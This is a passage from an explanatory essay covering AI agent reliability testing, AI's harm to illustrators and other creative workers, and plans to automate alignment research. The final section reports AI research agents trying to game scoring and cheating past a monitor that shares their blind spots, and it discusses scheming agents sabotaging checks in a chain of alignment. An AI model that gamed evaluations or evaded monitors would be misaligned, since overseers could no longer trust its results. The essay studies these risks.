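Most existing studies cannot separate the effect of capability on reliability from the effect of deliberate work to make models more reliable. To separate them, a developer would have to train models that differ only in size, give them identical further training, and run them on the same tasks. If the larger models were more consistent, waiting for scale would be a reasonable plan. But if they were only more accurate, and became consistent only after training aimed at consistency, developers would have to do that training rather than wait.

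Researchers would also need to keep the tasks fixed for several years, because harder tests make progress look slower than it is for users whose work stays the same. They would need to keep the tasks secret so that developers could not train on them. The results should show the success rate for each task as well as the average, because the average alone cannot show whether the range of tasks where success is uncertain is shrinking or has just moved.

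Five attempts are too few for this purpose. An agent with a 90% success rate gets through five attempts without a failure 59% of the time, so it will often look as good as one that never fails. If an agent succeeds in n independent attempts without a single failure, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

3/n

Showing that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000.

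The invoice company from the earlier example can do a version of this without waiting for researchers. It would save money by ending its checks once the agent got fewer than 1% of invoices wrong. With 1,000 invoices a month, a clerk could check a random 300 in about ten hours. If the clerk finds no mistakes, the company can stop checking the rest, at least until the model or the invoices change.

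## Can harm to creative workers be repaired later?

AI is already taking work from illustrators and writers, and it will probably take more as it improves. A legislature can act now to help them or wait until it knows more, but waiting is reasonable only if the harm can be repaired later. Money can replace lost fees when people can prove what they lost. It is much harder to give someone back a career they have left, or to find experienced illustrators if nobody trained them. Economists have measured output and earnings fairly well, but they have hardly measured how many people leave these careers or never start them.

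### Pixiv after the image generator

On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan launched NovelAI, an image generator that drew in the style of Japanese comics and animation for as little as $10 a month. Its users soon posted many images to Pixiv, the largest website for this kind of art. By November about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were. A comic character needs the same face and clothes in every panel, and the generator could not keep them consistent.

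*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) used this gap to estimate how AI affected people who were already posting their work. The method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in a group exposed to some event and subtracts the change in a similar but less exposed group. If illustrators' uploads fell by 12% and comic artists' by 2% over the same months, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 10%, since the season or a change to the website could explain the shared 2%. The data cover about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists and end in March 2023.

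Before the launch, uploads by the two groups had moved together. Afterwards, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration about 30% less, which can reduce illustrators' income because they try to turn admirers into paying subscribers. Bookmarks fell most for the games and series with the most AI pictures. Uploads showed the same pattern more weakly (p = 0.075). This supports the view that AI pictures competed with human ones, and that illustrators were not simply discouraged by the news.

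Illustrators varied widely around this average. The most active 1% cut their uploads by about 15%, while the less active half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped less experienced people with sketches and details.

Among illustrators who usually linked their posts to a shop or subscription page, the estimated fall was 14.3%. This figure needs more caution than the 10.1% because it compares these illustrators with comic artists who also sold their work, and those artists posted about 12% more after the launch relative to other comic artists. The same estimates imply that illustrators who sold their work kept up their uploads slightly better than those who did not. The 14.3% is therefore right only if the illustrators who sold their work would also have posted more without AI.

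The comparison has other weaknesses. The true effect on illustrators was larger than 10.1% if AI also hurt comic artists a little, but smaller if some viewers moved from illustrations to comics. Kim and colleagues follow each person only until their last post, so someone who gave up altogether disappears from the data instead of counting as zero. Uploads also don't measure income, since an illustrator who posts less on Pixiv may be busy with a paying client.

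The comparison would be harder to make today because comic artists are no longer a sheltered group. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that British comic artists have lost jobs to AI and that clients have hired some of them to redraw AI output.

### Earnings, jobs and surveys

Data from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short jobs, give a better view of income. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) covers about 80,000 of its freelancers up to April 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, writers, editors and proofreaders saw their monthly jobs fall by 2% and their earnings by 5.2%, relative to freelancers in less exposed occupations. Designers and artists lost almost exactly as much after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney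 came out. The average freelancer made only about $200 a month on the site, so a 5.2% fall is roughly $125 a year.

Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a later summary of the research, reports that the declines were still growing when the data ended, six to eight months after each launch. Freelancers with the best records lost the most, perhaps because AI let cheaper competitors produce similar work. Like the Pixiv data, these figures leave out people who had already left, because Hui and colleagues could see only accounts still active in April 2023. They also could not see work that freelancers found elsewhere.

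National figures for the United States suggest less harm. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) ranks artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, from dancers (about 0.04) to music directors and composers (about 0.70). Through 2023, earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall behind the others, though in some estimates employment grew more slowly. Makridis adds in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, an article for the polling company Gallup, that exposed artists' earnings rose a little in 2023 and lost some of that gain in 2024, while their hours stayed higher. Their hourly pay may therefore have fallen. The ranking also measures exposure only to language models, so it could miss much of the effect of image generators on illustrators.

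More recent job counts are far worse. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (September 2026), Politano counted more than 200,000 jobs lost in American creative industries over four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost over 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and publishing lost more than 70,000. The only comparable losses came during the recessions of 2001 and 2008, whereas these occurred without a recession.

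Politano does not claim to know how many of these job losses AI caused. Hollywood companies have also merged, studios have moved production abroad, and audiences have turned to people who make videos for social media. He thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital part of the arts is losing jobs while live entertainment grows. But the end of the streaming boom would also have eliminated film crew jobs without affecting concert halls, so this pattern is weak evidence of AI's influence.

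Illustrators report large and growing losses. In the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, a 2026 survey of 549 people by the British trade body, 46% had lost work because a client chose AI, up from 32% in 2025. The fullest account of the results is in a Beijing newspaper, 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). More than half of the respondents had earned less from illustration than the year before, and 22% had lost over half of that income. Among respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the rest.

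With 549 respondents, chance could move the 46% by about four percentage points either way, which is too little to explain a 14-point rise. Differences in who replied might explain some of it. The association asked illustrators to pass the survey on and told them it would use the answers in campaigning, so people who had lost work had more reason to reply. The survey report also warns against blaming AI for everything, because the economy was weak and clients had been cutting creative budgets for years.

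### How all of these findings can be true

The studies cover different years. The Pixiv and Upwork data end in spring 2023, when image generators still made obvious errors such as drawing hands with six fingers. The national earnings figures end in 2024, and the job counts and the illustrators' survey cover 2026. The effect could have been small in 2023 and large in 2026, and the growing losses on Upwork suggest that it was growing.

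Lost work and lost income are different measures, because someone can lose a commission to AI and still earn well that year. In a survey of about 600 British photographers, 58% had lost work to AI, yet respondents reported a 10% rise in income, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026).

Averages can also hide the worst cases. Suppose 100 illustrators each earn £20,000, and then 36 of them lose £1,000 each and ten lose £10,000 each because AI takes some of their work. Average earnings fall by nearly 7%. If the ten who lost half their income then leave for other jobs, the remaining 90 earn £19,600 on average, only 2% less than before, and an economist who surveys working illustrators may not find a drop large enough to report.

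Some illustrators have lost that much. 新京报 reports that, of those who could estimate how much income they had lost to AI in the past 12 months, more than half said at least £2,500, four in ten at least £5,000 and nearly a quarter at least £10,000. This implies an average loss of at least about £3,400. If everyone in the 46% lost as much, the average over all respondents would be nearly £1,600 a year, compared with about $125 for the Upwork freelancers. Those who could give a figure may well have lost more than the others. But a larger average loss for illustrators is plausible, because illustration can be a professional's whole livelihood, whereas many people on Upwork take a small job every few months.

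The oldest evidence is therefore the best for separating AI's effects from other causes, and the most recent is the worst. AI has reduced work for some creative people, and the harm has probably grown since 2023, but no trustworthy figure yet exists for AI's share of the American losses.

### What people lose while they wait

Lost fees are the easiest harm to repair. If an illustrator loses £5,000 a year for four years, a payment of £20,000 plus interest would restore the money, provided she can show what she lost. She often can't, because a publisher that uses an image generator doesn't tell the illustrators it would otherwise have hired, and many of them never learn about the job.

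No study described here follows people who leave creative work because of AI, so nobody knows how many have left or how many would return. Both of the careful studies of 2022 and 2023 stop tracking people when they leave, which is when the harm may have become permanent. Some would surely return if commissions did, but others will have sold their equipment, lost touch with the art directors who used to hire them, or found a job with a pension they don't want to give up.

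People also worry that AI will take the small jobs that beginners learn from. No one has measured this well either. Some evidence suggests the opposite, since AI hurt the most experienced freelancers on Upwork and the most active illustrators on Pixiv more than the rest. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) draws on a study of 3,300 people in eleven countries who are training for creative work. But the study would miss people who decided against training, and Adobe sells AI tools to the people it surveys.

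If fewer beginners trained, the damage would last a long time. Suppose a trade normally takes in 100 beginners a year, and the number drops to 50 for five years. A generous grant could then bring in 150 a year for the next five years, which would restore the total. But 15 years after the drop began, the trade would still have only half the usual number of people with 10 to 15 years' experience. No grant could make the later recruits gain experience faster, because experience, like some research, has serial depth.

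The illustrators' survey gives more evidence that habits are changing. Of those surveyed, 62% had received AI images from clients in a brief or a set of visual references, and 36% had had to copy, alter or redraw an AI picture. Clients had pushed 31% to accept lower fees and 27% to deliver sooner. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* reports the survey's conclusion that AI is changing how commissions are "structured, valued and carried out". A client who has spent three years paying someone £100 to tidy up a generated cover may think £600 for an original is absurd, even if a court later makes the generator more expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma within a single trade, though nobody has tested how easily such habits would reverse.

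### Napster

Politano compares the present with what happened to recorded music. Around 2000, people used the file-sharing service Napster to download albums that sold for $15 in shops. The band Metallica and the Recording Industry Association of America sued Napster and won, and Napster went bankrupt.

The market changed anyway, because new ways to share files appeared faster than companies could shut them down, and the threat of piracy limited what anyone could charge. Spotify and Apple Music eventually offered nearly all recorded music for about the price of one album a month. Streaming has never brought in as much as CDs did at their peak, even before adjusting for inflation. Musicians came to depend more on concerts and merchandise, which their recordings partly served to advertise.

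The rights holders sued almost at once and still lost this market, so the case is a warning against relying on a quick legal victory as well as against delay. A court could close one company but could not make listeners willing to pay $15 again. Courts will have the same difficulty with image generators if people can run them on their own computers.

Illustrators are in a worse position than musicians were. Napster's users still wanted Metallica's songs, so the owners of those songs had something to license when streaming arrived. A publisher with a generated cover doesn't need any particular illustrator's picture. Musicians could also tour, but people who draw book covers have no obvious equivalent.

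Makridis is reassured by similar history. Photography reduced the demand for painted portraits, concert musicians feared the phonograph, and digital compression cut the income from recordings, yet each time the arts adapted. He is right about the arts, but the survival of painting was little help to a fifty-year-old portrait painter whose sitters had gone to the photographer. A government that cares mainly about a lively culture in 2040 can wait longer before acting than one that wants to protect the people who work in the arts now.

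### Hollywood's early contracts

American screenwriters and actors got protection unusually early. The writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), and the actors for 118, according to their union, SAG-AFTRA. Both strikes ended with contracts that included terms on AI. The writers' contract, for example, required studios to tell writers when material given to them came from an AI system. ChatGPT was less than a year old when the writers settled, and the unions had very little evidence about how studios would use it.

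The 2023 terms helped the writers when they negotiated again in 2026. According to the summary by the Writers Guild of America (WGA), those terms stayed in force unless the new contract changed them, so the writers started from what they had already won. They added little on AI, and The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the first summary "fairly light" on the subject.

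The actors got more. By 2026 they were worried about synthetic performers, AI-generated characters such as Tilly Norwood that could take a part without imitating any real actor. The new contract sets the standard that a synthetic performer should bring "significant additional value" over a live actor, according to WGAU's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). Producers commit to this only softly, stating that they "do not intend" to use synthetic performers in human roles otherwise, according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026).

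People in the industry had expected the union to ask for a stronger protection, a "Tilly Tax" that would make producers who used a synthetic performer pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned in the role. This would have removed much of the reason to replace actors, but TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that, according to two studio sources, studios would never accept it. The contract instead gives the union notice and a chance to bargain if studios start using synthetic performers.

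The union will be bargaining without the threat of a strike, its strongest leverage. The contract lasts four years instead of the usual three, so actors cannot strike over the issue until 2030, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. Some had argued that four years was too long when AI was changing so fast. The studios proposed the longer term, and according to SAG-AFTRA's magazine, *Summer 2026* (2026), they paid enough to make it worthwhile. More than 91% of those who voted approved the contract, though only about 19% of members voted.

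Most of Hollywood is now under contract for just as long. The writers' contract runs until May 2030. *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump* (Ray, 2026) reports that directors ratified their deal in June, and performers in television animation ratified theirs in October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). Even at the slower of METR's two rates, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double almost seven times in four years. That rate is for software, not acting, but a union that needs a new rule in 2028 may have to rely on employers to agree to it voluntarily.

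The 2023 contracts were a good way to act on poor evidence because they expired after three years, when the unions could correct them. They did not prevent overall job losses. Film and television lost nearly a third of their American jobs over a period that includes both strikes and the contracts that followed. Their AI terms protect the people a studio hires but cannot make it produce more films.

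Few illustrators could copy this approach. A strike works when a few employers need many of the same people at once, but illustrators work alone for thousands of clients. Brookings notes that freelancers in the United States also face legal obstacles to forming unions.

Websites can act faster than unions or legislatures. In May 2023, seven months after NovelAI's launch, Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers could filter out AI pictures. Newcomers who posted mainly AI illustrations had been uploading about 15 a month each, ten times as many as established illustrators. Kim and colleagues' analysis ends before the rules began, so it can't show whether they helped. But Pixiv could quickly reverse the rules if they didn't, so there is little risk in trying them early.

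### A payment for copying

The largest late remedy so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay to authors and publishers. That is about $3,000 per book for nearly 500,000 books, and authors often have to share it with their publishers. The payment compensated them for books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. It "was not about training at all", according to *AI and Artists in 2026*, an article by the software company NerdHeadz. The judge had already ruled that training a model on books was fair use.

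Still, it shows that a lawsuit can produce a great deal of money years after the copying. The lawsuit worked partly because the copying had left evidence, so lawyers could compare lists of pirated files with lists of registered books. American copyright law also sets a minimum payment for each work, so authors did not have to prove they had lost income.

No such list exists of writers who have lost work to AI. A novelist whose books were in the pirate libraries could get a payment even if she had lost no readers to AI. Someone who first published in 2025 would get nothing from the settlement, though she may have to compete with the AI-written books now on sale. *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes research that found thousands of self-published books on Amazon that were at least half AI-generated. The settlement therefore provides little evidence about whether the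 harm from lost work could be repaired later.

### Copyright law in late 2026

Governments have not settled whether developers need permission to train on other people's work, and the main jurisdictions have started from different places.

The oldest rule is the European Union's 2019 directive, which lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for computer analysis, unless the owner has reserved the right. Legislators wrote it before people could generate pictures from a written description. It now governs the training of image generators, so illustrators who don't want their work used must object in a machine-readable form. If an illustrator first heard of the rule in 2023, her objection could not remove her pictures from models that companies had already trained. The EU's AI Act has since required developers to publish a summary of their training data.

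In Britain the government proposed a similar system in December 2024. Among respondents to its online consultation, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and only 3% chose the government's plan. In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for that plan without choosing another. The Association of Illustrators ran its 2026 survey partly to give evidence to a new government after the prime minister's resignation, and 98% of respondents said developers should have to ask permission. In Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, a representative of British creators says the government "must act now".

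The United States has left the matter to its courts. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled within days of each other in cases about training AI on books. Both sided with the AI company on the training itself, but one thought that training would often be unlawful if the AI's output flooded the market for the original works. He ruled for Meta because the authors suing it gave no good evidence that this was happening. In September 2026, the US government sided with the developers, as described earlier. Most of the lawsuits are still undecided.

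Under the Meta ruling, authors need studies of market harm to win, but good studies take years. Kim and colleagues published the current version of their study in May 2026, more than three years after its data end. A court or legislature that insists on research of that quality will always be judging AI from several years earlier.

### When better evidence is worth the wait

There are still good reasons not to rush. Many of the 200,000 job losses Politano reports had nothing to do with AI, so a fund for everyone who lost a job would spend much of its money on people who lost work because of mergers and the end of the streaming boom. AI also helps some creative workers. According to Makridis, about a quarter of American artists use it often, mainly for ideas and small tasks. Adobe found that advertisements for creative jobs in the United States rose over six months, though it has an interest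 in saying so and advertisements don't show how many people were hired. But a legislature that made AI tools expensive could hurt people who rely on them.

The more serious risk is choosing the wrong remedy and believing it has solved the problem. Most of the political argument is about permission to train on artists' work, but the harm on Pixiv seems to have come largely from competition with AI pictures, and a fully licensed generator would have caused it too. A licence fee pays people for pictures they have already drawn, in proportion to how many they own. It may be fair for other reasons, but it does little for a young illustrator who has few pictures to license and no commissions.

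Waiting for better evidence of who was harmed could save money but end some careers. Suppose 1,000 illustrators have each lost £5,000, but AI caused the loss for only 400 of them. If a government pays everyone now, it spends £5 million, including £3 million on people AI did not harm. If it spends three years identifying the 400, it saves the £3 million, but 100 of the 400 give up illustration for good while they wait. The government has then saved £30,000 for each illustrator who left. Some people would accept that trade-off and others would not, but paying everyone would not waste the £3 million, since it would go to illustrators who lost income for other reasons.

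The case for waiting is stronger when the payments are large, permanent and hard to withdraw, and much weaker for help that doesn't depend on why someone lost work. Brookings recommends retraining and better protection for freelancers, who usually have no unemployment insurance or employer's pension. An illustrator who loses her clients needs this help whether the cause is an image generator or a recession.

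Governments could also begin collecting the evidence they say they are waiting for. A tax office already has records of who declared income from illustration in 2022 and what the same people earn now. If it published anonymous figures each year, economists, who now study only the people who stayed, could see how many had left, what work they had moved into and whether any came back. They would still have to work out how many left because of AI.

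## Can alignment research be left to later AI systems?

Better AI might help with alignment research. One leading plan for controlling superintelligence is to leave much of this research to AI. People would first align a system that is about as good at research as they are. That system would then help them align a slightly stronger one, which would help with the next, and so on. Researchers call this *automated alignment research* when AI systems do most of the work. If the plan succeeds, people can defer most of the problem, because they only have to solve the first and easiest part themselves.

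OpenAI announced a version of this plan in 2023. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever would try to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. The team would build a trustworthy AI researcher as good as a human one, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that for many tasks, including alignment research, judging work is easier than producing it. If he is right, a few people could supervise many AI researchers.

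*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the plan as a chain of agents. People first have to confirm that Agent 0 is not *scheming* (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Agent 0 then helps them find out whether Agent 1 is scheming, Agent 1 helps with Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the previous agent will be able to do the research needed to align it.

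Small risks add up over a long chain. If each step has a 5% chance of letting a misaligned agent through, the chance that ten steps all go well is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If people can cut the risk at each step to 1%, the chance of success rises to about 90%. Later agents might be better at catching mistakes, which would improve these odds, but a single scheming agent could sabotage every check after it.

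### Research that people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a detailed case for trying to do so. He points out that people may only have to build AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, which cannot be harder than aligning superintelligence themselves and is probably much easier. They may also have little choice but to use such AI, because if AI is speeding up capability research by then, people who do all the alignment research themselves will probably be too slow to keep up.

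The easier goal may still be out of reach. Carlsmith thinks a lot depends on whether people can tell good research from bad, which is much easier for some research than for other research. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its users. Most experimental work is less clear-cut, but researchers can test its claims with further experiments, and mathematicians can check a proof. In what Carlsmith calls *conceptual* research, people can only think and argue, as in philosophy, where people still disagree about very old questions. This includes deciding which dangers to look for in a system that nobody has built, or whether the evidence for its safety is good enough.

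Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways to judge conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the system's help. The physicists might have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, or split the question into parts small enough to check. Methods like these, which use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, are called *scalable oversight*.

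A method that passed many such tests would deserve some trust on questions without a known answer. It is hard to say how much, because string theorists can confirm the answer in the test, but nobody can confirm a claim that a superintelligence will never turn against people. Carlsmith himself worries more about conceptual research than about any other kind.

People can also look at how an AI system arrived at its work. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect probably could not have invented so many consistent details. A superintelligent suspect could, so the detective would need other evidence of honesty. Similarly, people need to know more about what an AI system is trying to do when its research is harder to check.

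In a LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader objected that capability research may always be easier to automate than alignment research. The reader argued that a company can measure progress in capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure, while alignment ultimately depends on human judgement and a failure may be final. If the reader is right, what Cotton-Barratt calls the safety tax would rise just as people handed alignment research over to AI systems.

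### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic has tried automating alignment research on problems where results can be clearly scored. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), which it published in April 2026, describes an experiment in which a small model stood in for people and a larger one for a superintelligence. The small model taught the larger one, for example by judging which of two chatbot answers was better. The small model made many mistakes, and the larger model had to learn from its judgements without copying its mistakes.

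The researchers measured success by the share of a performance gap that the larger model recovered:

PGR = (a − w) / (s − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the larger model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers, and a is its accuracy when it learns from the weak teacher. The score is 0 if the larger model only matches its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

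Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result closed 23% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the larger model could have reached. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and closed 97% of the gap. If the teacher had been right 60% of the time and the larger model could have reached 80%, the researchers would have raised the larger model's accuracy to 64.6% and the agents would have raised it to 79.4%. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

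The comparison was uneven. The two people would have worked a combined 112 hours at eight hours a day, and they were adjusting known methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on that test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried the agents' methods on other tasks.

The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. Another top method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the larger model worse at coding. The researchers tried one of the agents' better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

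The researchers suspect that they set up this last trial badly, and they tested only one idea on Sonnet 4. But the failure matters because the whole plan depends on findings from one model also holding for a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. It also says that the company chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

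People still contributed to the agents' success by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did a little less than three times as well as the people, instead of four times. The agents also tried to game the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had foreseen. The researchers disqualified the attempts they found, but the surprise is a bad sign for any plan that relies on people anticipating how an AI doing research might mislead them.

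### Ten failures with a score

Anthropic's second experiment, in August, dealt with faults that users might actually encounter. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes how agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten such faults in small, openly available models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, choose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour, and a method did not count if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

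On each test, the score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the training closed:

g = (x − b) / (1 − b)

where b is the model's result before training and x is its result afterwards. Each fault had three to five tests, which the researchers combined with a *geometric mean*. For three tests, this means multiplying the three shares and taking the cube root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on the third would get zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving the model on just one test.

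The table gives the best result for each fault, and the size of the larger model on which a leading method still worked.

| Fault | Safety gap closed | Larger model's size, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% | 2 times |
| Making claims that a source does not support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Seeking power | 41% | 4.7 times |
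| Revealing private information | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2 times |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2 times |

For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The best methods also mostly did well in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model tries to provoke another into behaving badly. When agents worked towards only one test, their gains did not carry over in this way. The choice of tests, which people made, was therefore an important part of the research.

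Some of these improvements leave most of the problem unsolved. If a model resisted users' mistaken beliefs 50% of the time, closing 26% of the gap to 100% would raise that rate to 63%.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs, while experienced safety researchers closed 20%. But this compares the agents' best methods with the average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. The 28 people who took part across seven of the faults each had up to eight hours to design a method and could not test it and try again, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault.

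Taking the best of 150 results also exaggerates success. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the comparison as head-to-head.

The agents may be worth using even if people could match them with more time. Each costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the computing power for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200. The agents did as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a person's idea, so a company might get more from its researchers by having them design tests.

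One part of the study more closely resembled the chain of agents. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable but had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

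This is the best evidence so far that a weaker model can help align a stronger one. It reduces some of the doubt left by the failure on Sonnet 4, though it comes from a different problem. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and Anthropic's full training also had to address faults outside the ten. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The two models also had similar capabilities, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch's index, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger gaps in capability.

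A monitor flagged cheating attempts in 2.4% of the 1,601 transcripts from the main experiments, and none of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as their best. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor and the agents were both built on Opus 4.8, so the monitor might miss the same things the agents would, and the true rate of cheating could be higher.

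### Safety assessments that convince and are wrong

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could end in disaster even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Before people use an AI system, they need an estimate of how likely it is to be scheming. Research done without sabotage could still produce a reassuring estimate that is badly wrong.

Alignment research may be hard to leave to later AI systems, partly because developers cannot safely test a possibly dangerous system by, for example, putting it in charge of a power grid. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real system. People may consistently misjudge this, and an AI system that learns from their approval will then tend to make the mistakes they don't notice.

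People could also combine good evidence badly. Suppose they start out thinking there is an even chance that Agent 1 is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is three times as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds in its favour rise to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.002%. But all ten papers might depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers are worthless in that case, the risk is at least

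0.1 × 0.5 = 5%

which is almost 3,000 times higher. Each paper could be careful and correct about its own uncertainty, and the overall assessment would still be far too confident.

Human researchers make both kinds of mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in research done by AI. An AI may make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers won't know what to look for. Copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots. AIs can also produce so many papers that reviewers have to hurry, and their arguments may eventually become too difficult for any person to follow.

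The volume of AI-generated work is already a problem in mathematics, even though computers can check proofs. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) report in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that one laboratory released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, only some of which had machine-checked proofs. They also recommend checking separately that each proof addresses the claim as stated. Alignment researchers would need the same kind of check, because a correct result about a small model's honesty may not support a claim about a larger model's intentions.

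Most sciences eventually correct their errors. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. They lost some time, but the error endangered nobody. If people wrongly conclude that a superintelligence is safe, however, they may discover the mistake only after they have lost control of it.

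Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that alignment researchers will be able to read and understand the work of an AI researcher at about their own level, since alignment is their field. He adds that an AI researcher that is bad at choosing promising ideas can try many of them and repeat the most interesting experiments. He also reports that simple changes to training reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour almost to zero in Anthropic's models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. But he concedes that the company made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, despite working on them for much of 2025.

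A reader replied to Leike that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. Repeating an experiment with the same model would not expose a mistake that every copy makes. The reader added that even routine programming involves many small judgements, such as which results to plot and which patterns to point out, so people can't separate out the judgements and check only those. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, though those models learn from much of the same text.

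### What the August results can answer

In a direct response to Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues describe their own kind of research as comparatively safe to automate, because methods are judged by tests that people chose in advance. The first version of their report called such a test "an objective benchmark". A later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops that phrase and has a narrower title. The narrower claim is easier to defend, since people still have to decide what to test.

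In the August results, the agents' methods also worked on unseen tests, in a different kind of audit, and on larger models, so the agents must have changed the models' behavior more generally. This is evidence against the very pessimistic view that agents would only learn to pass the tests they were given.

But Bowkis and colleagues already expected agents to be good at raising their scores on a measure that people had chosen. They see this as an early stage of automation and worry mainly about a later stage, when agents choose what to measure and help decide whether a system is safe. The agents in the August study were not given either task.

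If a company's new model closes 65% of the safety gap in an audit, the company still has to consider, before release, what the other 35% might lead to, whether the model behaves worse when it does not suspect a test, and whether it has a fault that nobody thought to measure. Chen and colleagues list unmeasured faults among the main ways their approach could fail. An agent cannot reduce a fault that has no test, and some faults are too new or too rare to have one.

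They also expect progress to slow on harder problems. Their agents could test a method with half an hour of training, but some faults may appear only when a model works by itself for days. Watching a model for three days takes as long as 144 half-hour training runs.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest better tests of their argument. One team could have an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers, while another team uses AI to look for them. If the second team found nearly all the errors, there would be much less reason to fear a convincing but wrong assessment, although errors that arise naturally might be harder to spot. Researchers could also give AI agents the notes from a finished project, but not the outcome, and see whether the agents reach the right conclusion.

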